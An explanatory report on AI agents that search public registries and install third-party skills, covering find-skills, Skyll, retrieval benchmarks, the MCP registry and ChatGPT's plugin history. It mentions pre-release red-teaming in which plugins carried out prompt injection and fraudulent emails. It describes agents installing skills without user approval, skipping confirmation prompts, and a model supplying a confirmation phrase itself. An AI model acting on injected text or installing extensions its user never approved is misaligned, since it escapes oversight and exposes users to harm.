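# AI agents that find and install third-party skills on their own

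## How an agent comes to install a skill by itself

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, edit files, run programs and work through many steps with little supervision. Since late 2025 people have been extending such agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts. Authors publish skills in open online registries, much as programmers share software packages, and some agents can now search those registries and install what they find. Such an agent may therefore gain abilities after the developer has tested and released its model.

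### Models, harnesses, tools and skills

An agent is a model together with its harness. The model is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change when the agent acquires a skill. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It supplies tools, keeps files and memory, and enforces permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

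A tool is a single function that the agent can call, such as a web search, while a skill is a procedure. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a reusable module that covers when the procedure applies, what to do, and when to stop. A skill for market research, for example, would set out what to search for, in what order, and how to write up the findings. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds that a program can check a tool's declared inputs and outputs before use but can verify a skill only in part, which matters for safety.

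Anthropic introduced the common skill format as an open specification in October 2025 (Destefanis, Graziotin et al., 2026, *GitSkills*). Every skill contains a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic's web-artifacts-builder is typical of more elaborate skills. Its description limits it to complex web pages with many components, and its instructions are to run one script to set up a project, edit the code, and run another script to pack the result into a single file.

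Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied 767,430 skill folders for *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of how much skills help, and found that 59.9% contained only SKILL.md. Installing a skill therefore usually means adding text, and only sometimes a program. The text can still lead an agent to run commands, and what those commands can affect depends on the harness. Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party*, a study of one large registry, that identical skill text can carry different powers in different deployments.

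A third-party skill is one written by someone other than the model's developer, the harness's maker or the user. A registry is a public collection where authors publish skills, or other things an agent can connect to, and users or their agents search for them.

### From a description to full instructions

A harness normally places only the names and descriptions of skills in the model's context, the text the model works from. When a task arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions. If one seems to fit, the harness supplies the rest of that skill's SKILL.md file, followed by any scripts and reference files the instructions call for. AG2, a framework for building agents, has separate tools for listing the installed skills, loading a skill's full text, reading a bundled file and executing a script. A developer can give the agent only the listing and loading tools, which let it read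 skills without having AG2's tool for running their scripts.

Agents load skills in stages to save space in context. Li and colleagues put the median SKILL.md at about 1,200 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A hundred skills of that size would take up about 120,000 tokens before the user asked for anything. *@skills* (2026), which analyzed 56,245 skills, also concluded that skills are too large to keep permanently in context but small enough to fetch when needed.

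The model uses its own judgement to choose a skill, and it can choose wrongly. Destefanis and colleagues stress that the selection is probabilistic and that no compiler or other automatic check verifies it. The model may not read a useful skill if the description is vague, and unclear instructions may lead to faulty work without any error message.

Installing a skill places its folder where the harness will offer it to the model, usually in later sessions as well. Loading a skill reads its full text into the context for the current task. An agent may never load a skill it has installed, and it can load one without installing it. The manual for Vercel Labs' *skills*, a widely used installer, describes a command that writes a skill's files to a temporary folder and turns them into a prompt. The same installer has an update command that replaces installed skills with their latest versions, so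 an agent may later load text that differs from what a person approved.

### A worked case: find-skills

The web-hosting company Vercel publishes this installer, which supports 72 agents, and runs skills.sh, a directory that ranks skills by number of installs. It also offers a skill for finding other skills, called find-skills. Vercel's release announcement, *Skills v1.1.1*, presents find-skills as a feature for AI agents, alongside a non-interactive mode for automated work. Claude Marketplaces, an independent directory, reproduces the current text in *Find Skills* and gives the date of the last update as 21 August 2026.

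Suppose a person with find-skills installed asks Claude Code how to make an app faster, and the app is built with React, a common library for building web pages. The question does not mention skills, but find-skills is meant for any "how do I do X" question where a skill for X may exist, so the model may well load it. If it does, the agent follows six steps.

1. It identifies the domain (React) and the task (performance), and considers whether the task is common enough for somebody to have written a skill for it.
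2. It looks at the skills.sh leaderboard for a well-known skill in that domain.
3. If the leaderboard has nothing suitable, it runs a keyword search: `npx skills find react performance`.
4. It applies three rules of thumb to the candidates. It prefers skills with at least 1,000 installs and is wary of those with fewer than 100. It trusts official sources such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Vercel above unknown authors. And it treats a skill with scepticism if fewer than 100 people have starred its repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site.
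5. It tells the user what the skill does, who published it and how many installs it has, and gives the install command and a link.
6. It offers to do the installation. If the user agrees, it runs `npx skills add <owner/repo@skill> -g -y`.

The `-g` flag at the end of that command installs the skill in the user's own directory, where it is available across all projects, and the `-y` flag skips all of the installer's confirmation prompts.

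The user's "yes" in the conversation therefore replaces the installer's own prompts. This is reasonable if the agent has asked, since a second prompt adds little for someone who has just agreed. But the installer cannot check whether it did. If the model skips step 5, by mistake or because the user told it to get on with the job, the same command runs in the same way unless the harness stops it, for example with its own approval prompt for commands. Agents also have a practical reason to use the flag. Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* records a change of 8 September 2026, after which the installer exits with an error if it needs input and there is no interactive terminal. An agent working in the background has to supply the answers in advance or the installation fails.

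The quality checks in step 4 concern popularity and reputation, and none of them requires the agent to open the candidate's files. Popularity is some evidence of quality, because a flaw in a skill with 100,000 installs has had many chances to be noticed. But these checks provide little information about less popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the listings in ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, had no stars or comments in June 2026. The install count is also partly circular, because every agent that follows the rule and installs a skill raises the count that the next agent sees.

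### Fetching without installing: Skyll

Skyll is a search service that agents call directly while they work. Its makers object that somebody has to install ordinary skills before a session, and so has to know in advance which ones the agent will need. They offer Skyll as an alternative with "No pre-installation. No human intervention."

When an agent sends Skyll a query, Skyll searches skills.sh and a community registry, scores the matches from 0 to 100 for relevance and popularity, and returns the complete SKILL.md of each. The usage instructions in *Skyll*, on skills.sh, describe an agent that has to build a mobile app but lacks the expertise. It requests two results, copies the text of the top one into its context and continues the task. The reply includes the skill's source and install count, but the example has no step where the agent considers them or shows them to anyone.

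Skyll loads skills without installing them. This limits how long a bad skill can do harm, because its text lasts only for the session unless the agent saves it. It also makes review harder, because a person who later opens the agent's skills folder will not find the skill there, and the next search for the same task may return a different one.

Skyll appears to be used much less than find-skills. Its skills.sh listing showed six weekly installs, whereas find-skills ranked first on the leaderboard in skills.sh's *The Agent Skills Directory* on 23 September 2026, with 3.5 million total installs. By early November, Claude Marketplaces listed 4.1 million installs of find-skills. Install counts can exceed the number of users, because one person may install the same skill on several machines. The skills.sh figure for Skyll also excludes installs of its Python package, the recommended way to use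 it.

### A scale of autonomy

Arranged by how much the agent does before a person has any say, the possibilities run as follows.

- The user picks. With GitHub's *gh skill install*, a person can choose the repository, the skill and the agent from interactive menus.
- The agent proposes. It searches and recommends, and a person decides. This is find-skills when the agent follows its text.
- The agent installs and reports. The person learns of the new skill afterwards and can remove it.
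- The agent installs silently. The person learns of it only by looking.

Few products claim to operate at the two more autonomous levels, but the parts needed to build one are available. In *Skill-Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method by which an agent breaks a request into requirements, searches four marketplaces and returns a small set of skills, with its reasons and a list of any requirements left uncovered. They state that this moves the decision about what to acquire from the developer to the agent. A harness that installed the set immediately and displayed the summary would be at the level where the agent installs skills and reports them. Skyll works silently, as an agent at the last level would, but does not install skills.

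An agent's place on the scale depends partly on the harness it runs in. With the same copy of find-skills, an agent can propose skills in a harness where the user reads each message, and install them silently in one that runs overnight unwatched. Some installations do not fit the scale. Singaraju (2026), in *Marketplace integrations now install provider skills*, announced that adding an outside service, such as a database, through Vercel's command-line program now also installs that provider's skills automatically. Whoever approves the database in effect approves the skills' instructions too, perhaps without thinking about them.

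### How many skills there are

Public collections of skills grew quickly in 2026. Li and colleagues had gathered about 37,000 skills in January, and by spring their raw snapshot held 2,014,000. Destefanis and colleagues counted nearly 3.8 million SKILL.md files on GitHub in July. SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 on 6 June according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), and over 4 million in November according to Chen and colleagues.

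| Collection | Date (2026) | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, marketplaces and partners combined | spring | 2,014,000 | Li and colleagues |
| Public GitHub repositories | July | 3,797,117 files, 1,877,981 of them distinct | Destefanis and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | 6 June | 1,640,440 | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
| SkillsMP | November | over 4 million | Chen and colleagues |
| skills.sh | 23 September | 1,522,971 | skills.sh |
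| SkillNet | November | over 500,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | November | over 85,000 | Chen and colleagues |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count many skills several times. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources. On GitHub, about half of the files are exact copies of another file. The June figure for SkillsMP is close to GitHub's number of distinct files in July, while the November figure is closer to GitHub's total number of files. Part of the apparent growth between June and November may therefore come from a change in what the site counts. A fair estimate is one to two million distinct public skills by mid-2026, and the true number is probably higher because GitHub's search does not reach every repository.

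No user can read through that many options, which is much of the reason for leaving the search to an agent. But when Chen and colleagues had an agent search ClawHub three times for skills for the same small spreadsheet task, the searches returned 11 different skills.

### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether the user should approve each installation, an organisation should decide in advance which sources to trust, or the agent should decide for itself within the limits the harness sets. Letting the agent decide is faster and more convenient, but tools for choosing skills have so far been designed mainly to find capable ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not consider security at any step.

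Another question is who should account for the capability that a skill adds. A developer tests a model before release with a particular harness and set of tools. Months later, a user's agent may install a skill by an author unknown to both the developer and the user, and complete a task that it failed in testing, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The model's developer, the harness's maker, the registry, the skill's author and the user all contributed to that result, but perhaps none of them ever tested the combination.

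## How agents search large public registries

Whoever approves an installation chooses among candidates that a search has already picked. Agents use the same few techniques to search for skills, single tools and tool servers, which are programs that offer a group of tools to any agent that connects. Each technique narrows a large collection to a short list, usually of three to ten entries, and the model considers only those.

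### Why a registry does not fit in the context

The full text of a large skill registry does not fit in a model's context. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of skill search, collected 17,810 public skills totaling about 37.1 million tokens. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ran Kimi K2.5, one of the models it tested, with room for about 254,000 tokens of input, which is less than 1% of the *SkillRet* collection. That collection contained only 1 or 2% of the public skills that existed by mid-2026.

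An agent's context window can hold only a modest number of skills, even if it loads just their names and descriptions. If each description took 50 tokens, a million of them would take 50 million. Tool definitions tend to be longer because they also list the arguments each tool accepts. The definitions from five common servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take about 55,000 tokens, according to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature described below. Anthropic also reports that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once more than 30 to 50 are available, so a larger context window alone would not solve the problem.

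### Keywords, meanings and combinations of the two

A search engine indexes the registry in advance, using either each entry's name and description alone or its full text as well. For each query, it scores every entry and returns the highest-scoring ones.

The usual keyword method is BM25. It gives an entry points for each query word that the entry contains:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length)]

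Here f(t) is the number of times word t appears in the entry, and IDF(t) is larger for words that few entries contain. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word add less to the score, and b controls how much long entries are marked down, since they are more likely to match query words by chance. BM25 is good at finding exact names, such as "PostgreSQL". But it gives no points to a skill for "performance optimization" when the query is "make my app faster", because the two have no words in common.

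Embedding search can match those two phrases. A neural network converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The engine ranks entries by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's, which is 1 when the directions are identical. It computes the registry's vectors once, so each search requires computing only the query's vector. This took Kang and colleagues about 21 milliseconds with a fairly small network on a fast chip.

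A hybrid search ranks skills both by keywords and by meaning. The two methods score on different scales, so Liu and colleagues combined the ranks instead, with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. Each method adds w / (60 + rank) to a skill's combined score, where the weight w is 0.5 by default. The formula favours skills that both methods rank fairly high. For example, a skill that comes first by keywords and tenth by meaning scores 0.5/61 + 0.5/70, or about 0.0153. A skill that comes third on both lists scores 0.5/63 + 0.5/63, or about 0.0159, so it ranks higher.

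### Recall@k

Researchers often measure a search by its Recall@k, the fraction of the correct entries that appear among the first k results, averaged over all tasks. One task in the SkillsBench benchmark is to identify days of flooding at river stations. Three skills were written for it, which cover downloading water levels, finding the official flood thresholds and counting the days. Suppose a search ranks these skills 1st, 4th and 8th, and ranks the only correct skill for a second task 7th.

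| | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task (skills ranked 1, 4 and 8) | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Second task (skill ranked 7) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 16.7% | 33.3% | 100% |

The choice of k matters because an agent sees only the results its search tool returns. If the tool returns five, the agent won't see the skill ranked seventh.

Recall@k is measured against a list of correct answers, so an equally good skill that isn't on the list counts as a miss. To measure how much this distorts results, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for skills in their test library that could substitute for one another, then merged the duplicates and removed skills that overlapped with the training data. The scores of all 19 search systems rose, by 3.3 points on average, but their ranking stayed the same. Recall figures may therefore be somewhat too low, while comparisons between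 methods are more reliable.

### When the model runs the search

In a direct search, the engine takes the task description as its query and returns one list. In an agentic search, the model chooses the queries and can run several. Liu and colleagues gave their agent instructions for searching this way, written as a skill. The agent breaks the task into parts, so it runs three searches for "build a REST API with auth and tests". It reads the names, descriptions and opening words of the results, rephrases the query if the results look wrong, and opens a candidate's full text when it needs to check. If several skills cover the same topic, it prefers the one whose source has the most GitHub stars.

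To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues built a library of 34,198 skills from two public directories, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates. They added the skills that SkillsBench provides for its tasks and treated these as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did the agentic searches in Claude Code.

| Search method | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
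| Direct, by meaning | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agentic, by keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agentic, by meaning | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agentic hybrid, names and descriptions | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agentic hybrid, full text as well | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model search repeatedly. With the same embedding index, Recall@5 rose from 47.0% for one direct query to 63.1% for an agentic search. Adding keywords and full text raised it only to 65.5%, and this gain may be slightly overstated because Liu and colleagues tuned the weights on queries derived from the same tasks. The best method still left about a third of the correct skills out of the first five results.

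The poor result for keywords, 26.6%, probably reflects the search tool used more than keyword search in general. Liu and colleagues used the text search built into the SQLite database, which by default returns only entries containing every word of the query. Each word the model adds shortens the list, which would explain why looking at ten results instead of five gained less than one point. Keyword search did much better in *Field-Aware Agent Skill Retrieval* (Goulart, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On an earlier version of the SkillRet data, a simple keyword method called TF-IDF achieved a Recall@10 of 70.9%, against 61.9% for a small embedding model. find-skills also has the agent search by keyword, so its results will depend heavily on how the engine behind the command treats those words.

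### How much of a skill to index

SkillRet tests search without asking an agent to do the tasks. Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write realistic requests that would each need one, two or three particular skills, without naming them. After filtering, the benchmark contained 16,129 public skills. Of these, 6,006 formed the library for 4,392 test requests, and the rest went into training data.

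BM25 had a Recall@10 of 59.4% on the test requests. The best general-purpose embedding model reached 76.2%, and a larger model that Kang and colleagues trained on requests for other skills reached 93.3%. Requests that needed several skills were much harder. A small embedding model found all three skills for 1.8% of the three-skill requests before this training and 42.1% after it. Real users may get worse results, because the test requests had a median length of 170 words, far more than many people type, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that short or vague requests are probably under-represented.

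The same study found that indexing the full text, rather than only names and descriptions, improved results for all three embedding models tested. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 11.4 points on NDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that gives more credit for correct skills near the top of the list. Liu and colleagues gained much less from full text. Their best configuration gave it only 5% of the weight in the similarity score, and gave the name and description 95%. The results may differ because full text matters most when the engine gets a single attempt, and less when an agent can open candidates and search again.

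Kang and colleagues also tried such a single-attempt search in a working agent. Each time Claude Code received a request, their software automatically searched 16,783 skills, without waiting for the model to request a search, and inserted up to three that were similar enough into the context. Over five trials of 80 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the average cost per trial fell from $0.86 to $0.78, with a practically unchanged pass rate. The saving is small, and Kang and colleagues give no margin of error, but it suggests that the inserted text saved at least as much as it cost.

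Goulart and colleagues compared joining a skill's name, description and body into one text with scoring them separately. Their method scores each of the three parts by keyword and by meaning, then either averages the six scores or combines them with a small neural network that has learned how much each should count. On SkillRet, averaging the separate scores raised Recall@10 from 72.8% to 74.0%, and the network reached 78.0%. On SRA-Bench, a larger benchmark with 26,262 skills, the network reached 83.8%, compared with 76.5% for a similar network using joined text. With keyword scores alone, however, separating the parts lowered Recall@10 on SRA-Bench from 64.8% to 55.6%.

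Every method that Goulart and colleagues tested found fewer correct skills as the library grew, though their own method declined least. None of these three studies searched more than about 34,000 skills, whereas public registries hold millions. Searching all of them would probably miss more correct skills, unless a filter such as popularity first removed most of the candidates.

### The official registry for MCP servers

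The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server might offer tools for reading a calendar or querying a database. The project that maintains the standard launched an official registry of public servers as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. In April 2026 the working group that runs the registry still had no date for general availability.

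The registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code. An entry gives the server's name, what it does, where to get it and how to start it. Names have the form `io.github.username/server`, and a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the name. This check shows who published an entry, but not whether the description is accurate or the server is safe. The maintainers leave security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the registry.

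The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project asks makers of agent software to use a marketplace or another registry built on top of the official registry, rather than connect to the official one directly. The project's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that these services copy new entries about once an hour and add their own information, such as user ratings, download counts and scan results. The MCP working group's charter excludes ranking servers or choosing between them on a user's behalf.

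The official registry's search matches server names and cannot search descriptions by meaning, according to MCPBundles, a service that connects agents to the registry. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, which documents a downstream registry, describes the same limitation and advises agents to search for `weather` and not for `weather forecast server`. The longer phrase finds a server only if that exact phrase is part of its name. A server named after its maker's brand may not come up, however well its description fits. Smithery, a separate public registry, searches both names and descriptions, by words and by meaning. An agent can therefore acquire different servers for the same job depending on which registry its harness consults.

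### Tool search built into models' platforms

Model developers now offer search features of their own. With Anthropic's, a developer sends the definitions of up to 10,000 tools with each request and marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the model's context. When Claude needs a tool, it writes either a BM25 query or a regular expression, a pattern that matches text by its characters. Anthropic's servers then search the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. By default, they add the full definitions of up to five matching tools to the context. This typically reduces the number of tokens used for tool definitions by more than 85%. Developers can also supply their own embedding search.

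OpenAI offers two versions of tool search. In one, its servers search the tools that the developer declared. In the other, the model issues a search request and the developer's application carries it out. GitHub Copilot's command-line version starts deferring tools once their number passes a threshold, but users can exempt the servers they rely on most. Where space allows, the Hermes agent from Nous Research shows the model a list of every deferred tool with the first sentence of its description, cut to 60 characters.

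These features resemble a registry search, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's server-side versions can return only tools that the developer has already supplied. The search determines when the model sees a tool that someone has already approved for the agent. When an agent searches a public registry, showing it a tool also amounts to approving that tool, unless a person or a rule makes approval a separate step. The distinction is less firm when the developer's own application runs the search, because the application can search any source the developer chooses.

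### What the search step decides

Developers write the text that agents search, so their wording affects which tool or skill an agent acquires, even when two entries do the same thing. In Anthropic's example for developers, a tool named `search_slack_messages` comes up for a wider range of requests than one named `query_slack`. The description "Search Slack messages by keyword, channel, or date range" likewise matches more queries than "Query Slack". This advice is sensible and helps agents, but the same edit works equally well for a tool that is harmful or worse than its competitors. BM25 and embeddings measure how closely a text resembles a query, not whether the text is true.

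A skill's description helps determine whether the skill reaches the short list, whether the agent picks it from that list and, after installation, whether the model loads it for a given task. In the keyword index that Liu and colleagues built, a word in the skill's name, which its author can change in seconds, counted twice as much as a word in the description or the body.

Indexing the full text makes misdescription somewhat harder because the agent will follow the body of the skill, but an author can still add popular search terms to it. Stars, ratings and scan results come from outside the author's text, but in the searches described here they can only help to choose among entries that already match the query. None of these three studies included authors who were trying to manipulate the ranking, so the recall figures describe a registry whose authors write in good faith.

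The short list limits both the agent and the person who approves the installation. A user who reviews five results can reject a bad skill but can't choose a better one ranked sixth. On Liu and colleagues' tasks, the best method's first five results left out, on average, about a third of the skills written for the task.

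## ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

ChatGPT was the first large case of a model choosing among extensions written by outside developers. OpenAI introduced plugins for it on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). That was about two and a half years before the common skill format appeared. Custom GPTs followed, then apps, and then a new kind of plugin that can contain skills. OpenAI has run both the model and the store throughout, and a person has nearly always installed the extensions.

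### How the first plugins worked

A plugin connected ChatGPT to a service on the developer's own servers. The developer wrote two files. One described the service's interface in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests that a web service accepts and the data each request needs. The other was a manifest, which gave the plugin's name, descriptions, login method and the address of the interface file. In OpenAI's launch post, the manifest for an example to-do list manager has one description for people ("Manages your TODOs!") and another for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs").

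A conversation with such a plugin went as follows.

1. The user chose which plugins to enable when starting the conversation.
2. ChatGPT put the documentation for those plugins into the model's context.
3. If the user asked for something that a plugin could do, such as adding an item to the list, the model wrote a request to the developer's server.
4. The server carried out the request and returned a result, which the model used in its answer.

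The model decided when to call a plugin, but it could call only those the user had enabled. It could not search a registry for others or add them itself.

Blobr's *ChatGPT Plugin and Its Security Challenges* gives the limits as 8,000 characters for the description written for the model and 120 for the one written for people. A user who relied on the short description knew little about the text that would influence the model. OpenAI's policy barred developers from using the manifest, the interface descriptions or the plugin's replies to steer the model's behaviour or tell it to avoid other plugins. A developer who quoted the rule in the forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)* called it ambiguous, because plugins were very hard to get working without some prompting of the model. Skills have the same problem, since their purpose is to instruct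 the model.

### Risks and review at launch

OpenAI and outside testers attacked the plugin system before its release. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions to the model that the user never intended. Such plugins could also send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI also warned that plugins might increase the harm from mistaken or misaligned actions because they let the model act in new areas.

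OpenAI limited the first release to a small group of users and plugins from 12 partners, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. It also hosted two plugins itself, a web browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms and a code interpreter that ran programs without internet access. With so few plugins, OpenAI could in principle test the model with each one before users did.

Later developers had to pass a review to enter the plugin store. *ChatGPT Plugin Review*, a post by the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, describes how its writer had about eight plugins approved within a few days. That suggests the process was quick, at least for one experienced developer, but it doesn't show how many bad plugins the reviewers caught.

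### Getting the model to ask first

Some plugin developers struggled to make ChatGPT check with the user before doing anything expensive. In the forum thread *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, one developer describes writing in the manifest that the model must get explicit confirmation before calling an expensive operation, which did not work. The developer then changed the interface file so that every request had to include one of a few set phrases, and ChatGPT kept asking for confirmation until the user typed one. The model still filled in the phrase itself, so the safeguard relied on it not doing so before the user had confirmed.

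OpenAI introduced a firmer way to require user confirmation in custom GPTs, the successors to plugins. A developer could mark an action as "consequential" in the interface file, and ChatGPT would then ask the user for confirmation every time and hide the "always allow" button. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example. The confirmation no longer depended on the model following a written instruction, but it did depend on the developer labelling the action honestly.

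### From plugins to GPTs and back to plugins

OpenAI opened plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers in May 2023, when more than 70 were available, according to Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus Users*. Developers had built thousands by that November, Gizmodo reported, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit".

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can configure for a purpose, and removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. A GPT combines instructions, reference files and selected features. It can also have actions, which call outside services much as plugins did. The GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. That figure can't be compared with the number of plugins, because a GPT doesn't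 have to connect to an outside service.

GPTs also left less of the choice to the model. Plugin users could enable several services and let the model choose between them, whereas GPT users chose a GPT with services its builder had already attached. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that the company does not audit or control how those services use or store users' data.

OpenAI then closed the plugin store. Users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Zapier, one of the original partners, gave its users the same final date.

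Next came apps, which connect ChatGPT to services through MCP, the open standard described earlier, and can display maps, forms and other interactive elements in a conversation. OpenAI began accepting apps for a public directory on 17 December 2025. TestingCatalog reported that submissions went through automated and manual checks of policy compliance, safety and reliability. TechBriefly (2025) reported that developers also had to provide testing guidelines and choose the countries where the app would be available, and predicted that the first approved apps would appear gradually in the new year.

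According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a Plugin Directory replaced the app directory on 9 July 2026. The new plugins have only their name in common with the 2023 plugins. They can package apps with skills, so OpenAI now distributes skills through its own store.

OpenAI is moving GPTs into this system. It announced on 11 September 2026 that it planned to retire them, and personal accounts can no longer create new ones. Most Enterprise workspaces lost that ability on 26 October and are due to lose their existing GPTs on 11 December, while government workspaces and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. When a GPT moves to the new format, its instructions become a skill inside a plugin, according to Pickaxe, but its builder has to rebuild any custom actions.

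### Installing a plugin in late 2026

A user can choose a plugin from the directory or accept one that ChatGPT suggests during a conversation. Such a suggestion fits the level on the earlier autonomy scale where the agent proposes and a person decides. Once the plugin is installed, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a company's workspace administrator can also install a plugin for all members at once, and a local plugin that a user creates by talking to ChatGPT is installed automatically.

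OpenAI also controls which plugins people are likely to come across. People can find a newly published plugin through a direct link or by searching for its name, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it, and developers cannot apply to be selected. Since 21 August, the rankings on web and mobile have favoured plugins that people keep using after installation, a measure that is harder to inflate than install counts.

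Permission to install a plugin is separate from permission to act. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists four settings, from asking every time to allowing all actions, although the standard account-wide menu leaves out the option to allow all actions. The default allows low-risk actions without a prompt. Trades and other financial transactions always need separate confirmation through a process that the financial provider controls. OpenAI seems to make an exception for particular providers, because its developer documentation, *Plugins*, still lists investment trades among the services that plugins may not offer.

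In September OpenAI extended the low-risk default to new connections to health data, explaining that more than 70% of Health feature users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. That figure suggests people find it convenient to skip the prompts, but it doesn't measure whether the prompts would have prevented any harm.

### What the current review can and cannot catch

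A developer must verify their identity before submitting a plugin. OpenAI then scans any skills in the package, and the scans must finish successfully before the developer can submit the plugin for review. For plugins that connect to a server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires a video demonstration, five test cases where the plugin should work and three where it should decline. In the sample submission, a plugin for searching notes must decline a request to transfer $100. Because the developer writes the test cases, they are better at showing that a plugin works than at exposing something the developer wants to hide.

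The rules on wording address self-promotion in search results. Developers may not name a tool `pick_me` or `best`, or write descriptions that encourage the model to prefer one plugin to another. They must also label whether each tool only reads data, can cause irreversible changes, or reaches the public internet. ChatGPT can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. Incorrect labels are a common reason for rejection, so developers' descriptions of their tools' actions are now checked, whereas the "consequential" mark could go unchecked.

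Plugins continue to change after approval, and OpenAI scans their servers daily. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a developer who adds a tool called `create_note`, changes one called `search` and deletes one called `archive_note`. The next scan removes the deleted tool at once. The new tool becomes available if it passes the automated checks, and users keep the old definition of `search` until the changed one passes.

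The scans compare only definitions, however, and OpenAI does not keep a copy of the server's code. If the developer leaves the definition of `search` unchanged but alters the server to store every query, the change takes effect immediately and the scans would not detect it. OpenAI can investigate user complaints and remove the plugin, but by then the server will have collected data.

Skills are easier to review than tools that run on a remote server. A skill's text is part of the package the developer uploads, so changing it requires a new version and a new review. A reviewer can read all of a skill's files, but can observe how a remote server behaves only during a test.

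### How self-installing agents differ

An agent with find-skills, the skill described earlier for searching Vercel's directory, can do more of the work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

| | ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | ChatGPT plugins, late 2026 | Agent using find-skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the extension | User | User, or ChatGPT by suggestion | Agent |
| Who installs it | User | User or administrator | Agent, after asking the user if it follows its instructions |
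| Who decides when to use it | Model | Model or user | Model or user |
| Who runs the catalogue | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some catalogues imported by administrators | Vercel |
| Who develops the model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer |

In 2023, ChatGPT could only misuse a plugin that the user had already accepted, whereas a self-installing agent can make a mistake earlier, by installing an extension that nobody has considered.

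The last two rows of the table matter because a company that runs both the model and the store can enforce its decisions in both. OpenAI could build a confirmation rule into ChatGPT and reject plugins that mislabelled their actions. It could also shut down every plugin on a single day, as it did in April 2024. An open registry can delist a skill, but copies already in users' folders will keep working until someone deletes them.

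Some catalogues don't hold the files they list. Agent Skills' catalogue entry *OpenAI GPT Converter* describes a skill that turns other skills into custom GPTs, and gives a command that installs the skill from its author's GitHub repository. The command points to the latest version, so the author can change what the next user installs without submitting anything to the catalogue.

OpenAI's control created two problems for developers. Thousands of plugins stopped working because the company preferred another product, and developers whose plugins OpenAI does not promote now have to find users some other way. Developers who publish skills openly avoid both problems, since no single company can withdraw a skill from every agent.

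The contrast is also weaker in OpenAI's current products than it was in 2023. Administrators can import a catalogue of plugins from GitHub and have it update daily. Codex can also run plugins that the public directory rejects. The directory doesn't accept plugins that contain lifecycle hooks, which some plugins depend on, but OpenAI tells the developers of those plugins to let users install them manually in the desktop version of Codex.

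Since 31 August 2026, ChatGPT's desktop browser has also let the model discover and use tools that supported websites provide, without a separate connection. Existing confirmations for visiting websites and taking sensitive actions still apply, but the user no longer installs or chooses the tools in advance.

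## The case for letting agents install skills without asking

Few people argue outright that an agent should install any skill it chooses. The makers of Skyll, the search service that gives agents skills while they work, come closest when they describe its ranked results as "giving agents freedom to discover". Most of the arguments come from programmers and companies who build or defend agents that run with little supervision. They think that asking a person about each step is very burdensome and protects very little, and their reasoning extends to installing skills.

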